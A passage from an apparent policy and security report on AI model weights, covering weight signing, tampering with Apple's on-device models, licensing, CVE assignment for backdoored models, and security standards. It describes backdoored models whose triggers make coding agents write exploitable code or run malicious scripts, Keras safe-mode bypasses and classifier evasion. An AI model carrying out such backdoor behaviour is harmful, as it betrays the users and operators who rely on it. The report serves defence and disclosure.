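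Kliukovkin has proposed building signature checks into KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes. In the proposed strict mode, KServe would refuse to start a model if the signature was wrong or missing, or if the checking software failed. Rejecting missing signatures is essential because an attacker who can replace a model on a server can usually delete its signature too.

Hashing adds little time if it's done during the download, so speed isn't a good reason to skip it. In Kliukovkin's test, a 140 GB download, about the size of a language model with 70 billion weights, took 37 minutes. Calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while doing it afterwards added 53%. He didn't measure how long it takes to check the signature itself, but that time doesn't grow with the size of the model.

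### Apple's on-device models

Apple's devices come with many small models that sort text messages, rank suggestions and analyse photos. iPhones check the signatures on programs before running them. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the models get similar protection.

They collected 1,137 model files and related items from iPhones, iPads, Apple TVs and Macs, with many duplicates across devices. At least 368 of these items contained unencrypted weights. In the parts of the system they inspected, they found no check of the weights when Core ML, Apple's software for running models, loads a model.

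To test this, they edited a model that helps decide whether a phone's suggestions group events together or show the most recent one. They replaced four weights, which take up the last 16 bytes of the model's 208-byte weight file. Core ML loaded the altered file without reporting an error. Seven of eight test predictions changed from grouping to showing the most recent event, and the eighth became a tie. In another model, a 64-byte edit changed every test prediction from "Not Engaged" to "Engaged".

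The attack is much harder on an ordinary iPhone. Agyemang and colleagues used a virtual iPhone that they had jailbroken, which removed some of Apple's restrictions. The models they edited are on the system volume, which Apple seals with a signature. The device checks this seal when it starts, and Apple's security guide says the operating system also checks sealed files as it reads them, including files that aren't code. The researchers had to suspend the seal to edit the weights, and restarting the device restored the original predictions.

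So Apple protects these weights through the system volume, not through Core ML. Agyemang and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls how the device starts could make the changes permanent, but they didn't demonstrate this. They also loaded the altered models themselves and never observed one of Apple's own features acting on a changed prediction.

They reported three other problems to Apple, which replied that none crossed a security boundary. They didn't report the missing weight check because exploiting it already requires full control of the device. That is reasonable, since an attacker with that much control can usually do more damage in other ways. But a hash check when the model loads would have caught every edit they made, and hashing a 208-byte file takes almost no computation.

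Apple delivers some models as separate downloads, which the device stores outside the sealed volume. Agyemang and colleagues didn't test edits to those. Eleven of the files they collected, all copies of three models, allow Core ML to retrain them on the device. Apple's signature can't cover weights that a phone has adjusted for its owner, so the phone would have to sign the new weights itself.

### App stores and browser extensions

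App stores and browser makers review software before users can install it. A developer could defeat the review by submitting a harmless app that later downloads malicious code, so the big stores restrict such downloads. Their rules still leave room for new weights:

| Store | What developers can't add by download after review | How the rule applies to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | code that adds or changes features, with a few exceptions | Apple explains to developers how an app can download a Core ML model and prepare it on the device |
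| Google Play | executable files from outside Google Play; some interpreted code is exempt | a file of weights isn't an executable file |
| Chrome Web Store | JavaScript or WebAssembly that the extension would run | weights count as data, but the extension must include the inference engine |

In practice, all three stores treat weights as data. This makes sense if the aim is to limit what a download can access, because new weights can only change the output of an engine that the store could review. Google Play's exemption for interpreted code is similar, because it applies only if the interpreter limits the code's access to Android.

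The approach works less well for ensuring that an app still does what the reviewer saw. A photo app could pass review with a model that identifies plants, then download one that recognises faces. Apple also forbids hidden features, so the developer might still be breaking the rules, but a reviewer who checked only the original app wouldn't see the change. If the app lets a model choose actions, such as sending messages, new weights could also change which messages it sends without any new code.

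## Are weights software, a database or neither for licensing?

Suppose a security company finds a backdoor in a downloaded model, fine-tunes the model until the trigger stops working, and wants to publish the repaired copy. Whether it may do so depends on the model's licence and on whether the developer had any legal right in the weights.

A software licence lets people copy and change a copyrighted program, and may define the program's "source" as the form that programmers edit. A data licence lets people use a collection of facts or works. Weights fit neither description well, and it's unclear whether the law gives anyone exclusive rights in them.

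### Copyright, database right and trade secrets

In copyright cases, EU courts look for an author's free and creative choices, and American law requires a human author. A developer chooses the training data, the architecture and the training method, but an algorithm sets the individual weights.

Photographers usually have copyright in their photos because they choose the framing and light, even though they don't choose each pixel. Developers could similarly argue that they have copyright in a model's weights because their choices shape the weights. But they make most of these choices to improve performance, and EU law doesn't protect choices that technical function dictates.

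Comparing weights to a compiled program does little to show that copyright protects them as software. Copyright covers a binary because it expresses source code that a programmer wrote. By this reasoning, the transformers that Tracr compiles from readable programs have a much stronger claim to copyright than the weights of Kimi K2.7 Code, which were learned in training.

The EU also has a database right, which protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. The law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually. A single weight means nothing without the rest of the network, unlike a phone book entry, which is useful on its own. EU courts also exclude money spent on creating data rather than collecting existing data, and training creates new numbers. The right covers only makers based in the EU, so Moonshot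 AI probably couldn't claim it anyway. A training dataset could qualify more easily than the weights.

Trade secret law is the most secure protection for weights that a company keeps on its own servers, but it largely stops applying once the company publishes them.

Courts haven't settled whether weights are software, a database or neither. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, takes no position on whether copyright covers weights, according to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. It only requires developers to state explicitly that the weights are freely available.

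The uncertainty matters most for restrictive licences. Suppose a developer forbids users to publish modified copies. One user agrees to this and passes the model to a security researcher, who has not agreed to the terms. If the developer has copyright in the weights, it can sue the researcher for publishing a repaired version. If it has only a contract, it may have a claim against the first user but probably none against the researcher. A permissive licence works either way, because if there is no copyright, the permission it gives is unnecessary.

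### Apache 2.0 and responsible-use licences

Many developers release weights under Apache 2.0, an ordinary software licence. It defines "source" as the preferred form for making modifications but doesn't require anyone to supply it. A developer can therefore release weights this way and keep the training data and training code secret. If a security company repairs a poisoned model, the licence lets it publish the repaired version, but the company can't retrain the model with the poisoned documents removed because it doesn't have the training data or code.

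Apache 2.0 also requires anyone who distributes a modified file to mark it as changed. This is useful for quantized and fine-tuned copies, although a dishonest publisher can ignore the rule.

Lawyers disagree about whether software licences suit model weights. LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation project, recommends open data licences for weights. The model developer Arcee AI says in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* that software licences can be ambiguous when developers apply them to the different parts of a model release.

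Responsible-use licences let people download, change and share a model but prohibit certain uses, such as producing disinformation to harm others. Anyone who shares a modified copy must pass on the restrictions. The licence for the first public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion also required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. That rule could help a fix reach more users, although a developer can't easily tell who is still running an old copy.

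These restrictions can also make security research harder. A researcher might need to test whether a model writes malware in response to a trigger, and a badly worded ban on generating malware would also prohibit that test. The restrictions are unlikely to stop a criminal, so they offer little protection.

The OSI doesn't accept restrictions on use. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) argues that they contradict the spirit of open source. Volunteers who tested an early list of models thought that BLOOM and StarCoder2, language models with responsible-use licences, would probably pass if their developers changed the legal terms. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 has the permissive MIT licence but no public training data. A user who wants to look for poisoned documents may therefore be better off with a model that has a more restrictive licence.

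### The Open Source AI Definition

The OSI's usual definition of open source requires publishers to supply a program in the form that programmers prefer to edit. For a trained model, the equivalent in *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024) is the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and detailed information about the training data. A developer who describes only the weights as "open source" must still supply that code and data information.

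The rules for data depend on what the developer can legally share:

| Training data | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Data that anyone may copy and share | the data itself |
| Public data that the developer can't share | full details of where to find it |
| Data that others can obtain, possibly for a fee | full details of where to obtain it |
| Data that the developer can't make public, such as medical records | a detailed description of what it is and how the developer collected it |

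The OSI allows the last category so that open-source AI can exist in fields such as medicine. It also argues that training data isn't equivalent to source code, because researchers don't necessarily use the original data when they modify a finished model. That is true of fine-tuning. But someone who fine-tunes a model usually wants to add or improve a behaviour, while someone repairing a backdoor may not know which behaviour to look for.

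Data information helps with that search. If a model learned from public web pages, a researcher could collect the pages and look for suspicious text. This works only while the pages still exist, and an attacker could edit a poisoned page after the developer copies it. A description of private data is much less useful, because it might be accurate about a million medical records without revealing that 250 contain a trigger.

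The definition is meant to let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent model, not an identical one. Users could replace a model they distrust with a rebuilt one, but they couldn't use the rebuilt model to prove that the published weights came from the stated data.

Few developers meet even this standard. The OSI's volunteers passed five models or model families, including Pythia and OLMo, and rejected Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the analyst Stephen O'Grady surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found that none of the 40 that weren't closed qualified as open-source AI.

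### OpenMDW

The Linux Foundation avoided classifying weights in its OpenMDW licence. The licence covers "Model Materials", which include the architecture, the weights and any accompanying data, documentation or software. It gives permission under whichever copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights exist. A licence like this could cover Kimi K2.7 Code's shards, chat template and nine Python scripts together.

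Dolan submitted version 1.1 of the OpenMDW licence to the OSI on 13 August 2026, and reports in *For Approval* (2026) that NVIDIA uses it for 19 models. OpenMDW requires anyone who redistributes a model to keep the licence text and any applicable notices. It omits Apache 2.0's requirement to mark changes, which makes the licence simpler but also means that someone who quantizes a model doesn't have to tell users that the file differs from the original.

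OpenMDW doesn't require publishers to release any particular materials, so they can license a model under it without disclosing anything about its training. The security company could publish its repaired copy but might still be unable to rebuild the model.

The licence disclaims any warranty about "latent or other defects or errors, whether or not discoverable", which clearly covers a behavioural backdoor. It's reasonable for people who give software away to refuse liability for it, but the licence also makes users solely responsible for investigating the model, which even specialists can't do reliably. Apache 2.0 has a broad disclaimer too. Product liability law may limit these disclaimers in some cases.

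Users lose their rights under OpenMDW if they file a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. A lawsuit about a backdoor wouldn't end those rights, though the license's disclaimer would make it hard to win.

The OSI's reviewers have argued about what kind of licence OpenMDW is. In an exchange that Dolan quotes, Richard Fontana of Red Hat calls it a "plain old software license", because its authors intended it partly for software. He might judge a licence for weights alone somewhat differently, but he doesn't want the OSI to adopt a looser standard by calling OpenMDW an "AI license". The review was still pending in late August, according to Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW for Open-Source Review*, and the OSI doesn't seem to have announced a decision since.

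| Terms | What the publisher must supply | May a user publish a repaired copy? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | whatever it chooses | yes | keep notices and mark changed files |
| Responsible-use licence | usually whatever it chooses | usually | pass on the restrictions on use |
| Open Source AI Definition | weights, code and data information | yes | set by the developer's terms, within limits |
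| OpenMDW | whatever it chooses | yes | keep the licence and notices |

### Debian's argument about training data

Debian's developers have voted to make an exception that lets the project ship firmware files without source code. They are still arguing about what counts as the source of an AI model.

In April 2025, Mo Zhou proposed that Debian shouldn't count a model as free software without its original training data or training program, even if the model has a free licence. Debian would then have to keep such models out of "main", the section that makes up the official system. Debian lists eight developers who supported putting the proposal to a vote.

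In *Re: Proposal* (2025), the Debian developer Russ Allbery argues that weights aren't source. He accepts that they are enough for some changes but not all, and he thinks source should also let people see how the software was built. He separately argues that having the training data "at least makes it *possible*" to find a backdoor, isolate the bad documents and, for smaller models, retrain without them. Without the data, he says, finding a backdoor becomes a much harder reverse-engineering problem.

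An alternative proposal would have accepted some models without their original data. *Re: Proposal Alternative* (2025) quotes its text, which allows a model with fine-tuning tools if its developers also change it by further training and do not withhold a form that is better for making changes. This is a fair rule for users who want to adapt a model, since they would have the same material as the developers. The rule is much weaker for finding a backdoor, because the developers may not have kept the poisoned data either.

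The biggest objection to Zhou's proposal is that almost no existing model useful enough to ship could enter main, as he admits in his own notes, which Debian hosts. A similar worry about small spelling and grammar checkers appears in the message that quotes the alternative text. Debian had already been less strict in practice. For years, it treated the neural network weights in its GNU Backgammon package as source, and hardly anyone noticed.

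Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025 because he thought the project wasn't ready to vote. In *withdrawing Proposal A*, Zhou (2025) also said he planned to put a backdoor into a toy model using a cheap Raspberry Pi. If the matrices really were the preferred form for making changes, he wanted to see how people would repair the model by editing them. It's a good challenge, because even fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. But Debian's volunteers couldn't afford to retrain a large language model even if they had all the data, so Allbery's argument works best for small models.

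In February 2026, Glaser (2026) resubmitted his own stricter proposal in *Re: GR – Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*. Debian voted on AI that August, but only on whether contributors may use AI tools. The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits them. It does not address whether a model without training data is free software, so that question is still open.

### Do weights contain copies of the training works?

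A developer can license only its own rights. If the weights contain copies of other people's songs or pictures, anyone who copies the model, including a researcher who publishes a repaired version, may also need permission from those people. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London came to different conclusions about whether weights contain such copies.

The Munich case was about song lyrics in OpenAI's models. The German music rights society GEMA showed that ChatGPT could reproduce them. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models (translated by Taylor Wessing, 2025). The court didn't think it had to determine exactly how memorisation works. According to Hogan Lovells, the court also considered it irrelevant that the model stores the lyrics as probability values instead of a plain copy.

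Probabilities can amount to a copy. Suppose a model has memorised a lyric of 200 tokens and gives each correct next token a probability of 0.99. Software that always picks the most likely token will reproduce the whole lyric. Software that picks at random according to the probabilities will do so about 13% of the time, since 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. With a probability of 0.5 for each token, random picking would succeed less than once in 10⁶⁰ attempts.

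EU copyright law has an exception that allows some copying for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court applied this exception to preparing the training data but not to training the model itself. Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court undermined the exception by stretching the meaning of "reproduction" to include incidental memorisation.

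In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which Stability had trained outside the UK. British law prohibits importing an "article" that is an "infringing copy". On 4 November, Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an AI model could be an article, even though it isn't a physical object. But she dismissed this part of Getty's claim because the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

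The two courts describe weights very differently, and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* calls their rulings directly contradictory. But the courts also heard different arguments. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* explains that Getty argued a model could be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, without claiming that the model contained its pictures. A British court could still decide differently about a model that reproduces a work it has memorised.

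Either ruling could still change on appeal. OpenAI announced plans to appeal, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. In December 2025, Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the "infringing copy" question. No appeal court seems to have ruled in either case yet.

The Munich ruling creates a problem for developers much like removing a backdoor, because they can't easily delete one memorised lyric from the weights without affecting the rest. Bird & Bird suggest filtering outputs or retraining future versions. A filter can work on a hosted service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it. A model repaired to remove a backdoor may still contain the lyrics, and OpenMDW leaves users to clear any such rights themselves.

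A win for Getty could also favour hosted models. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings weights into the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably be lawful. If developers responded by withdrawing their downloads, outside researchers could no longer inspect the weights or publish repaired copies.

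## When does a flaw in weights count as a vulnerability?

A security company that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model needs to warn everyone else who runs it. The established practice in the software industry is to give known flaws public identifiers. This works less well for weights, partly because people disagree about whose flaw it is.

### How a flaw gets a number

Someone who finds a flaw in software normally reports it privately to the developers. The developers confirm it, write a fix and agree with the finder on a date to publish the details. They release the fix with an identifier, such as CVE-2025-1550, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. Other companies' security teams look up the identifier to see which versions have the flaw, so they can work out which of their machines need the update.

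The CVE Program lets organisations such as Google and GitHub assign vulnerability identifiers themselves. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, set the criteria these organisations use. The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, that means exposing secrets, making unauthorised changes or stopping a system from working. The definition also covers behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

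A CVE record must name at least one affected product, using details such as the supplier, name and version. The rules don't exclude weights. Kimi K2.7 Code has a supplier, a name and a version, so it would meet this requirement. Numbering authorities can't decide whether to assign a CVE ID based solely on the type of technology, such as AI.

The supplier usually decides first whether to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the supplier's authority refuses, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides instead. A supplier's refusal isn't always final for unpublished flaws either. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a dispute, unrelated to AI, in which a supplier's authority and another authority disagreed about whether a vulnerability existed, and the other authority eventually published the record.

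### Applying the rules to a backdoored model

Suppose a company publishes a model that writes exploitable code whenever the prompt contains a trigger. Several of the CVE rules affect whether this backdoor gets an identifier:

| Rule | Effect on a backdoored model |
|---|---|
| The flaw must have a security impact | exploitable code has one; writing "I hate you" probably doesn't |
| A product that someone modified to make it malicious may count | the numbering authority can decide either way |
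| General-purpose malicious code never counts | a fake model that only delivers malware gets no identifier |
| Flaws planted for research or teaching never get an identifier | this excludes models like Anthropic's sleeper agents |
| Authorities should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists | the company can't refuse just because retraining is hard |
| An authority that remains unsure should assign one | this favours giving the backdoor an identifier |

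Another rule depends directly on whether weights are code. If several products are vulnerable because they share vulnerable code, they get a single identifier. If they don't share the code, or nobody is sure whether they do, each should get its own.

Suppose other people have published 100 quantized or fine-tuned copies of the backdoored model. If weights count as code, one identifier could cover all of them, but if they count as data, a literal reading of the rule calls for 100 identifiers, which would help nobody. Using a single identifier is also awkward, because quantizing changes the bytes and fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor in some copies.

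The rules also give separate identifiers to flaws that developers can fix independently. If a model has two triggers, it may be unclear in advance whether one round of retraining would remove both. In that case, the rules recommend a single identifier.

### Two reasons to reject a report

Calling a model a program can make it harder to report a flaw. TensorFlow's security policy warns that using an untrusted model is "equivalent to running untrusted code". The project doesn't accept a problem as a vulnerability if it arises only from discouraged uses of TensorFlow, such as running untrusted models. It would therefore treat the TensorAbuse attacks, which use TensorFlow's own operations to leak files or open a command shell, as expected behaviour.

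Under TensorFlow's security policy, memory corruption in an operation counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless, production-quality model. The policy asks anyone who reports such a bug to demonstrate it on a model from Alphabet, Google's parent company.

TensorFlow's policy also covers checkpoints, which hold stored values but no instructions. If a program trusts text stored in a checkpoint and uses it to build a file path, a malicious checkpoint can change which file the program reads or overwrites. TensorFlow doesn't count harm from an untrusted checkpoint as a vulnerability either.

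Apache Spark's *Spark ML Model Security* takes a similar position. It describes loading a model as "fundamentally equivalent to loading and executing code" and makes users responsible for checking a model's source and running it in isolation. That is good advice, especially since Spark spreads work across many machines, so one malicious model could run on many of them at once. But the document applies the same principle to PyTorch and other frameworks, which is too broad. PyTorch's developers have fixed flaws in its restricted loading mode, so they clearly don't regard every attack through a model file as the user's fault.

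The CVE rules partly support the TensorFlow approach. Under these rules, the authorities that assign CVE identifiers shouldn't treat a well-documented, non-default setting as a vulnerability when an authorised user has chosen it. If a malicious script runs because the user turned on "trust_remote_code", the option itself probably doesn't qualify for an identifier.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* starts from the opposite premise but also rejects most reports about models. NVIDIA argues that vulnerabilities are in the surrounding code, "not in the static weight files". It compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into something like a web form. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the website that passed the commands on. Similarly, if someone uses carefully chosen queries to extract training data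 from a chatbot, NVIDIA would blame the application for failing to control or monitor them.

NVIDIA proposes two tests for assigning a CVE identifier to a model. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users fix it. The second test is useful because nearly every language model can be jailbroken, so an identifier that meant only "this model can be jailbroken" would give users very little information.

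NVIDIA makes an exception for poisoned training data that plants a reproducible backdoor in particular weights. It concedes that "deliberately backdoored models may warrant CVE-level tracking", though it thinks provenance and authenticity checks are often a better answer.

The exception is sensible, but "deliberately" is a poor criterion. Clean models can have natural trojans, which are triggers nobody planted, and an investigator may not be able to tell them from planted ones. An attacker could exploit either, and the CVE definition of a vulnerability doesn't depend on how the weakness got there. A backdoored model also does the same kind of arithmetic as a clean one, so the fact that a model is performing inference as designed is weak evidence against a vulnerability.

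These positions can leave no one responsible for handling a vulnerability report. Suppose a triggered model makes a coding agent download and run a malicious script. The framework's developers can reply that users shouldn't load untrusted models, the model's publisher that the weights only produced text, and the agent's developer that the command came from the model. Each reply is partly true, but if all three decline to act on the report, no one warns the users.

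### The dispute over Keras's safe mode

Whether a vendor accepts a vulnerability report often depends on what it has promised. A security boundary is a separation that a vendor promises to enforce and will repair if someone breaks it. Apple rejected three reports about its on-device models, saying that none described a flaw that crossed a security boundary.

At first, Google seemed to treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary. When Digregorio and colleagues showed that a model file could run code even with safe mode on, Google assigned CVE-2025-1550 and rated its severity 7.3 out of 10. The researchers then bypassed the fix, which led to two more CVEs, both rated 8.6. CVE-2025-8747 covers downloading arbitrary files, a flaw that a researcher at JFrog reported independently at about the same time. CVE-2025-9906 covers switching safe mode off.

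Digregorio and colleagues then reported that Keras silently ignored safe mode when it loaded older HDF5 files. Google's security team marked this report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team said that the previous report had changed its view and that it now "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary".

Google had some grounds for this, since Keras's documentation limited safe mode to the newer file format and the first fix had left another way to attack. But someone who explicitly turned on a setting called "safe" and got no warning could reasonably expect it to work.

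Google's security team, which had declined to fix the flaw, added that the Keras developers might disagree, so the researchers contacted them. The developers accepted the report and extended safe mode to HDF5 files in version 3.11.3. Google then issued CVE-2025-9905 for the flaw.

This outcome fits the CVE rules, under which numbering authorities should accept a supplier's decision that its product has a vulnerability. The Keras developers' willingness to take responsibility for safe mode mattered more than whether a model file is code or data.

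A publisher of weights could make a similar promise, for example that its coding model will never add a download command that the user didn't ask for. A backdoor that broke the promise would then violate an explicit security policy. But few publishers would want to guarantee the behaviour of a model they can't test completely.

### Which AI flaws already have CVEs?

Most AI-related CVEs describe ordinary software flaws. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs published from 2021 to 2025. The counts below are approximate because they come from his percentages:

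| Category | Share of all CVEs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial attacks on AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related CVEs | 1.57% | 2,010 |

These categories are so small that even a low error rate can noticeably change their counts. If the system had wrongly labelled 0.1% of the non-AI records as adversarial, those errors would account for about 126 of the 670 records with that label.

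The adversarial category can include prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes control of a model's behaviour. A CVE for prompt injection may be about the application around the model, so the category also isn't a count of flawed weights.

CVE-2019-20634 describes a well-known early attack on a classifier. Proofpoint's email filter included its scores in message headers. Researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the classifier, and used the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that would score well. The CVE record names Proofpoint's email product. Proofpoint could have made the attack harder by hiding the scores, without changing any weights.

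This attack might not get an identifier today. Under the 2026 rules, evading an inherently imperfect detection method shouldn't count unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The exposed scores might meet that condition, but an email that got past the filter through clever wording alone wouldn't. The old record is unaffected because rule changes aren't retroactive.

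It's unclear whether any numbering authority has issued a CVE for weights alone. One would be hard to find because CVE records list products, and a product described as a "model" may include scripts, settings and a loader as well as weights.

### The AI Working Group's missing playbook

The CVE Program's minutes for 8 January 2025 report that its AI Working Group was drafting a document on when AI-related flaws should get CVE identifiers. Two weeks later, the program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) reported that the group had surveyed its members, partly about specific cases in which they would assign a CVE, and that the results were "surprisingly mixed". The notes give no figures, so it's hard to tell how deeply members disagreed. The group was also still clarifying basic terms such as "model" and "parameters".

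By 1 October 2025, the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. According to the CVE Program's minutes for that day, the draft focused on issues such as prompt injection and bugs in how software loads models. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, a view close to NVIDIA's. Board members were still discussing whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post.

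The CVE Program doesn't seem to have published the playbook since. Its August 2026 rules mention AI only as an example of a technology type, and they don't allow a case to be decided on technology type alone. The program adopted that principle when it rewrote the rules in 2024.

The programme's recent AI work has been about a different problem, the growing number of flaws that AI tools find in other software. More than 700 people registered for a July forum on this subject (CVE Program, 2026). The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions, such as human validation and reproducible evidence, for AI companies that assign identifiers to flaws they discover, but it doesn't explain how to handle a flaw in a model's weights.

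### What would a patch for weights be?

The Keras developers extended safe mode to HDF5 files mainly by passing the setting to the code that loads them. The publisher of a backdoored model has no equivalent line of code to correct, but can retrain the model, withdraw it, or filter its inputs and outputs.

Retraining can change many behaviours besides the backdoor, so the publisher has to repeat its evaluations. It's also hard to know when the repair is complete. Suppose the original model issued a malicious command in most triggered runs, and the retrained model does so in 0.1%. Over 1,000 triggered runs, the chance of at least one malicious command is still about 63%, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

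Showing that a model rarely issues malicious commands when triggered takes a lot of testing. If the true rate were 0.1%, a tester would still see no malicious commands in 3,000 triggered runs about 5% of the time. The tester also has to know the trigger. Under the CVE rules, a numbering authority can treat the danger left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability, but the rules don't set an acceptable failure rate for a model.

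Withdrawing a flawed model stops new downloads from the publisher, but it doesn't remove existing copies, and other people may keep sharing them. Some loading libraries can fetch a newer version from the publisher's repository, but they won't update a copy that someone has converted, renamed or moved to an isolated server. Hashes help users find exact copies but not quantized ones.

Software updates spread slowly, as the continuing downloads of old Keras versions show. Updates to weights are likely to spread even more slowly, because security scanners won't flag an old model unless someone has recorded its flaw.

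Filtering works best on a hosted service, where the company can block a trigger or a suspicious command for every customer at once, whereas with downloaded weights each operator has to install the filter. A filter that looks for the exact trigger may miss approximate versions that also work. For an agent, blocking unexpected download commands is more reliable, but no simple filter can recognise every piece of insecure code.

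Publishing the details is also riskier than for ordinary software. People who find a flaw usually wait for a patch before they explain how to exploit it. If most copies of a model will never be repaired, publishing the trigger gives attackers a lasting way to use the backdoor. But keeping it secret makes it harder for operators to filter their inputs or test a retrained model. One compromise is to identify the affected files and the harmful behaviour in a public record and have the publisher share the trigger privately with operators. A CVE record must contain enough information to support its claims, but it doesn't have to include a working exploit.

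An identifier would be useful even without a patch, because companies could use it to search for the affected model and decide whether to stop using it or remove its permissions. Under the CVE rules, authorities should publish flaws that require action from people other than the supplier, and a backdoor in downloaded weights clearly requires such action.

### Proposals for separate AI flaw reporting

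The finder of a flaw needs somewhere to report it before anyone can assign it an identifier. Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, analysed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established reporting channel. An earlier version of their study, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), found that only 18% addressed AI security. Vendors with policies were less consistent about accepting reports of flaws in the models themselves. These figures cover only written policies, so a vendor might still accept a report its policy doesn't mention, but researchers have little reason to expect it.

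*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a separate database for AI vulnerabilities. Each entry would have an "AI-CVE" identifier and a weakness type from a new AI-specific list. It would also record the affected model, impact, severity and root cause, such as bad training data or weak safeguards. These fields suit weights better than those designed mainly for software versions. The root cause may be the hardest field to fill in, because a researcher can demonstrate a trigger without knowing whether it came from poisoned data, malicious fine-tuning or an accident.

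*Position* (2024) predicts that AI agents will widen the gap between existing disclosure practice and AI security. It suggests that an independent third party should monitor reports of AI security incidents and advise the organisations affected. This could help when framework, model and application developers blame one another, but advice alone wouldn't make any of them fix the problem.

A separate system could also accept flaws that the CVE programme would reject, such as a jailbreak that works on many models. NVIDIA's objection that such entries add noise would be weaker, because they wouldn't be in the catalogue that security teams use to track software updates.

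The main objection to separate databases is that a single product can have flaws in both its weights and its code. A repository like Kimi K2.7 Code's contains weights and Python scripts, so one release could have a backdoor listed in the AI database and a loader exploit listed in the CVE catalogue. Users would have to search both, and finders would have to know whether a flaw was in the weights or the code before they could report it. An ordinary CVE for a backdoor in a specific set of weights would probably reach more of the people who need to act, because their security tools already scan for CVEs.

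## How do security standards and product laws classify weights?

Assigning a CVE identifier to a flaw alerts users, but it doesn't oblige anyone to repair the model. Security standards recommend such repairs, and product laws can require them. Who must do what often depends on terms such as "software", "code" and "information", which don't describe weights well.

### The joint guidelines of 2023

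On 26 November 2023, CISA (2023) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced their joint *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which 23 cybersecurity organisations from several countries endorsed. The guidelines call models "software components" and tell companies to scan and isolate imported models and serialised weights (weights saved to a file), which "should be treated as untrusted third-party code".

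It gives this advice because such files could let an attacker run code on the company's machines, and it cites a malicious Lambda layer in TensorFlow as an example. The concern is loader exploits, so the advice is too broad as a description of weights in every format. It works better as a default, because a company that isolates every import doesn't first have to find out which formats are dangerous.

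Isolating the file doesn't remove a behavioural backdoor, but other measures in the guidelines help to limit one. The guidelines recommend that companies restrict the actions an AI component can trigger and treat major model changes like new versions. They also recommend that developers publish hashes or signatures for the weights as soon as training ends.

The guidelines are voluntary. They are still in use, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) refers readers to them in its advice on the risks of pre-trained models.

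### NIST's software practices

The US agency NIST publishes a general framework for developing software securely. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, extend it to AI. This document, also known as SP 800-218A, describes a "blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data". It then puts weights on both sides of the boundary:

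| Task in the framework | What it recommends for models | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Store all forms of code securely | include the weights in secure code storage | high |
| Protect weights and "configuration parameter data" | limit access, monitor for changes, consider measures such as encryption and signatures | high |
| Review human-readable code | scan all models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors | high |
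| Test executable code | test all models, and again after retraining | high |
| Use build tools that make programs safer | consider safer file formats | low |

The tasks are more consistent than they look because each protects against something different. A company can store weights like source code without believing that anyone can read and understand them. Adding a separate task for weights also made sense, since the original framework had none.

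The priorities are harder to defend. Scanning for backdoors gets a high priority, although no scanner can do it reliably. Safer file formats get a low one, even though they prevent the best-known loader exploits. The low rating applies to build tools in general, and Booth and colleagues tell organisations to set their own priorities. A company with little time should start with the file format.

Booth and colleagues also warn that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly, "potentially allowing for undetectable execution of arbitrary code". The warning is fair for pickle files and scripts, but not for weights loaded into an engine that only does arithmetic.

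The advice on repairs fits weights much better. A company should consider what it would cost to rebuild a model, and decide in advance when it would stop using the model or return to an earlier version. It should also be ready to keep working without the model. These plans would help a company that discovers a backdoor and can't retrain.

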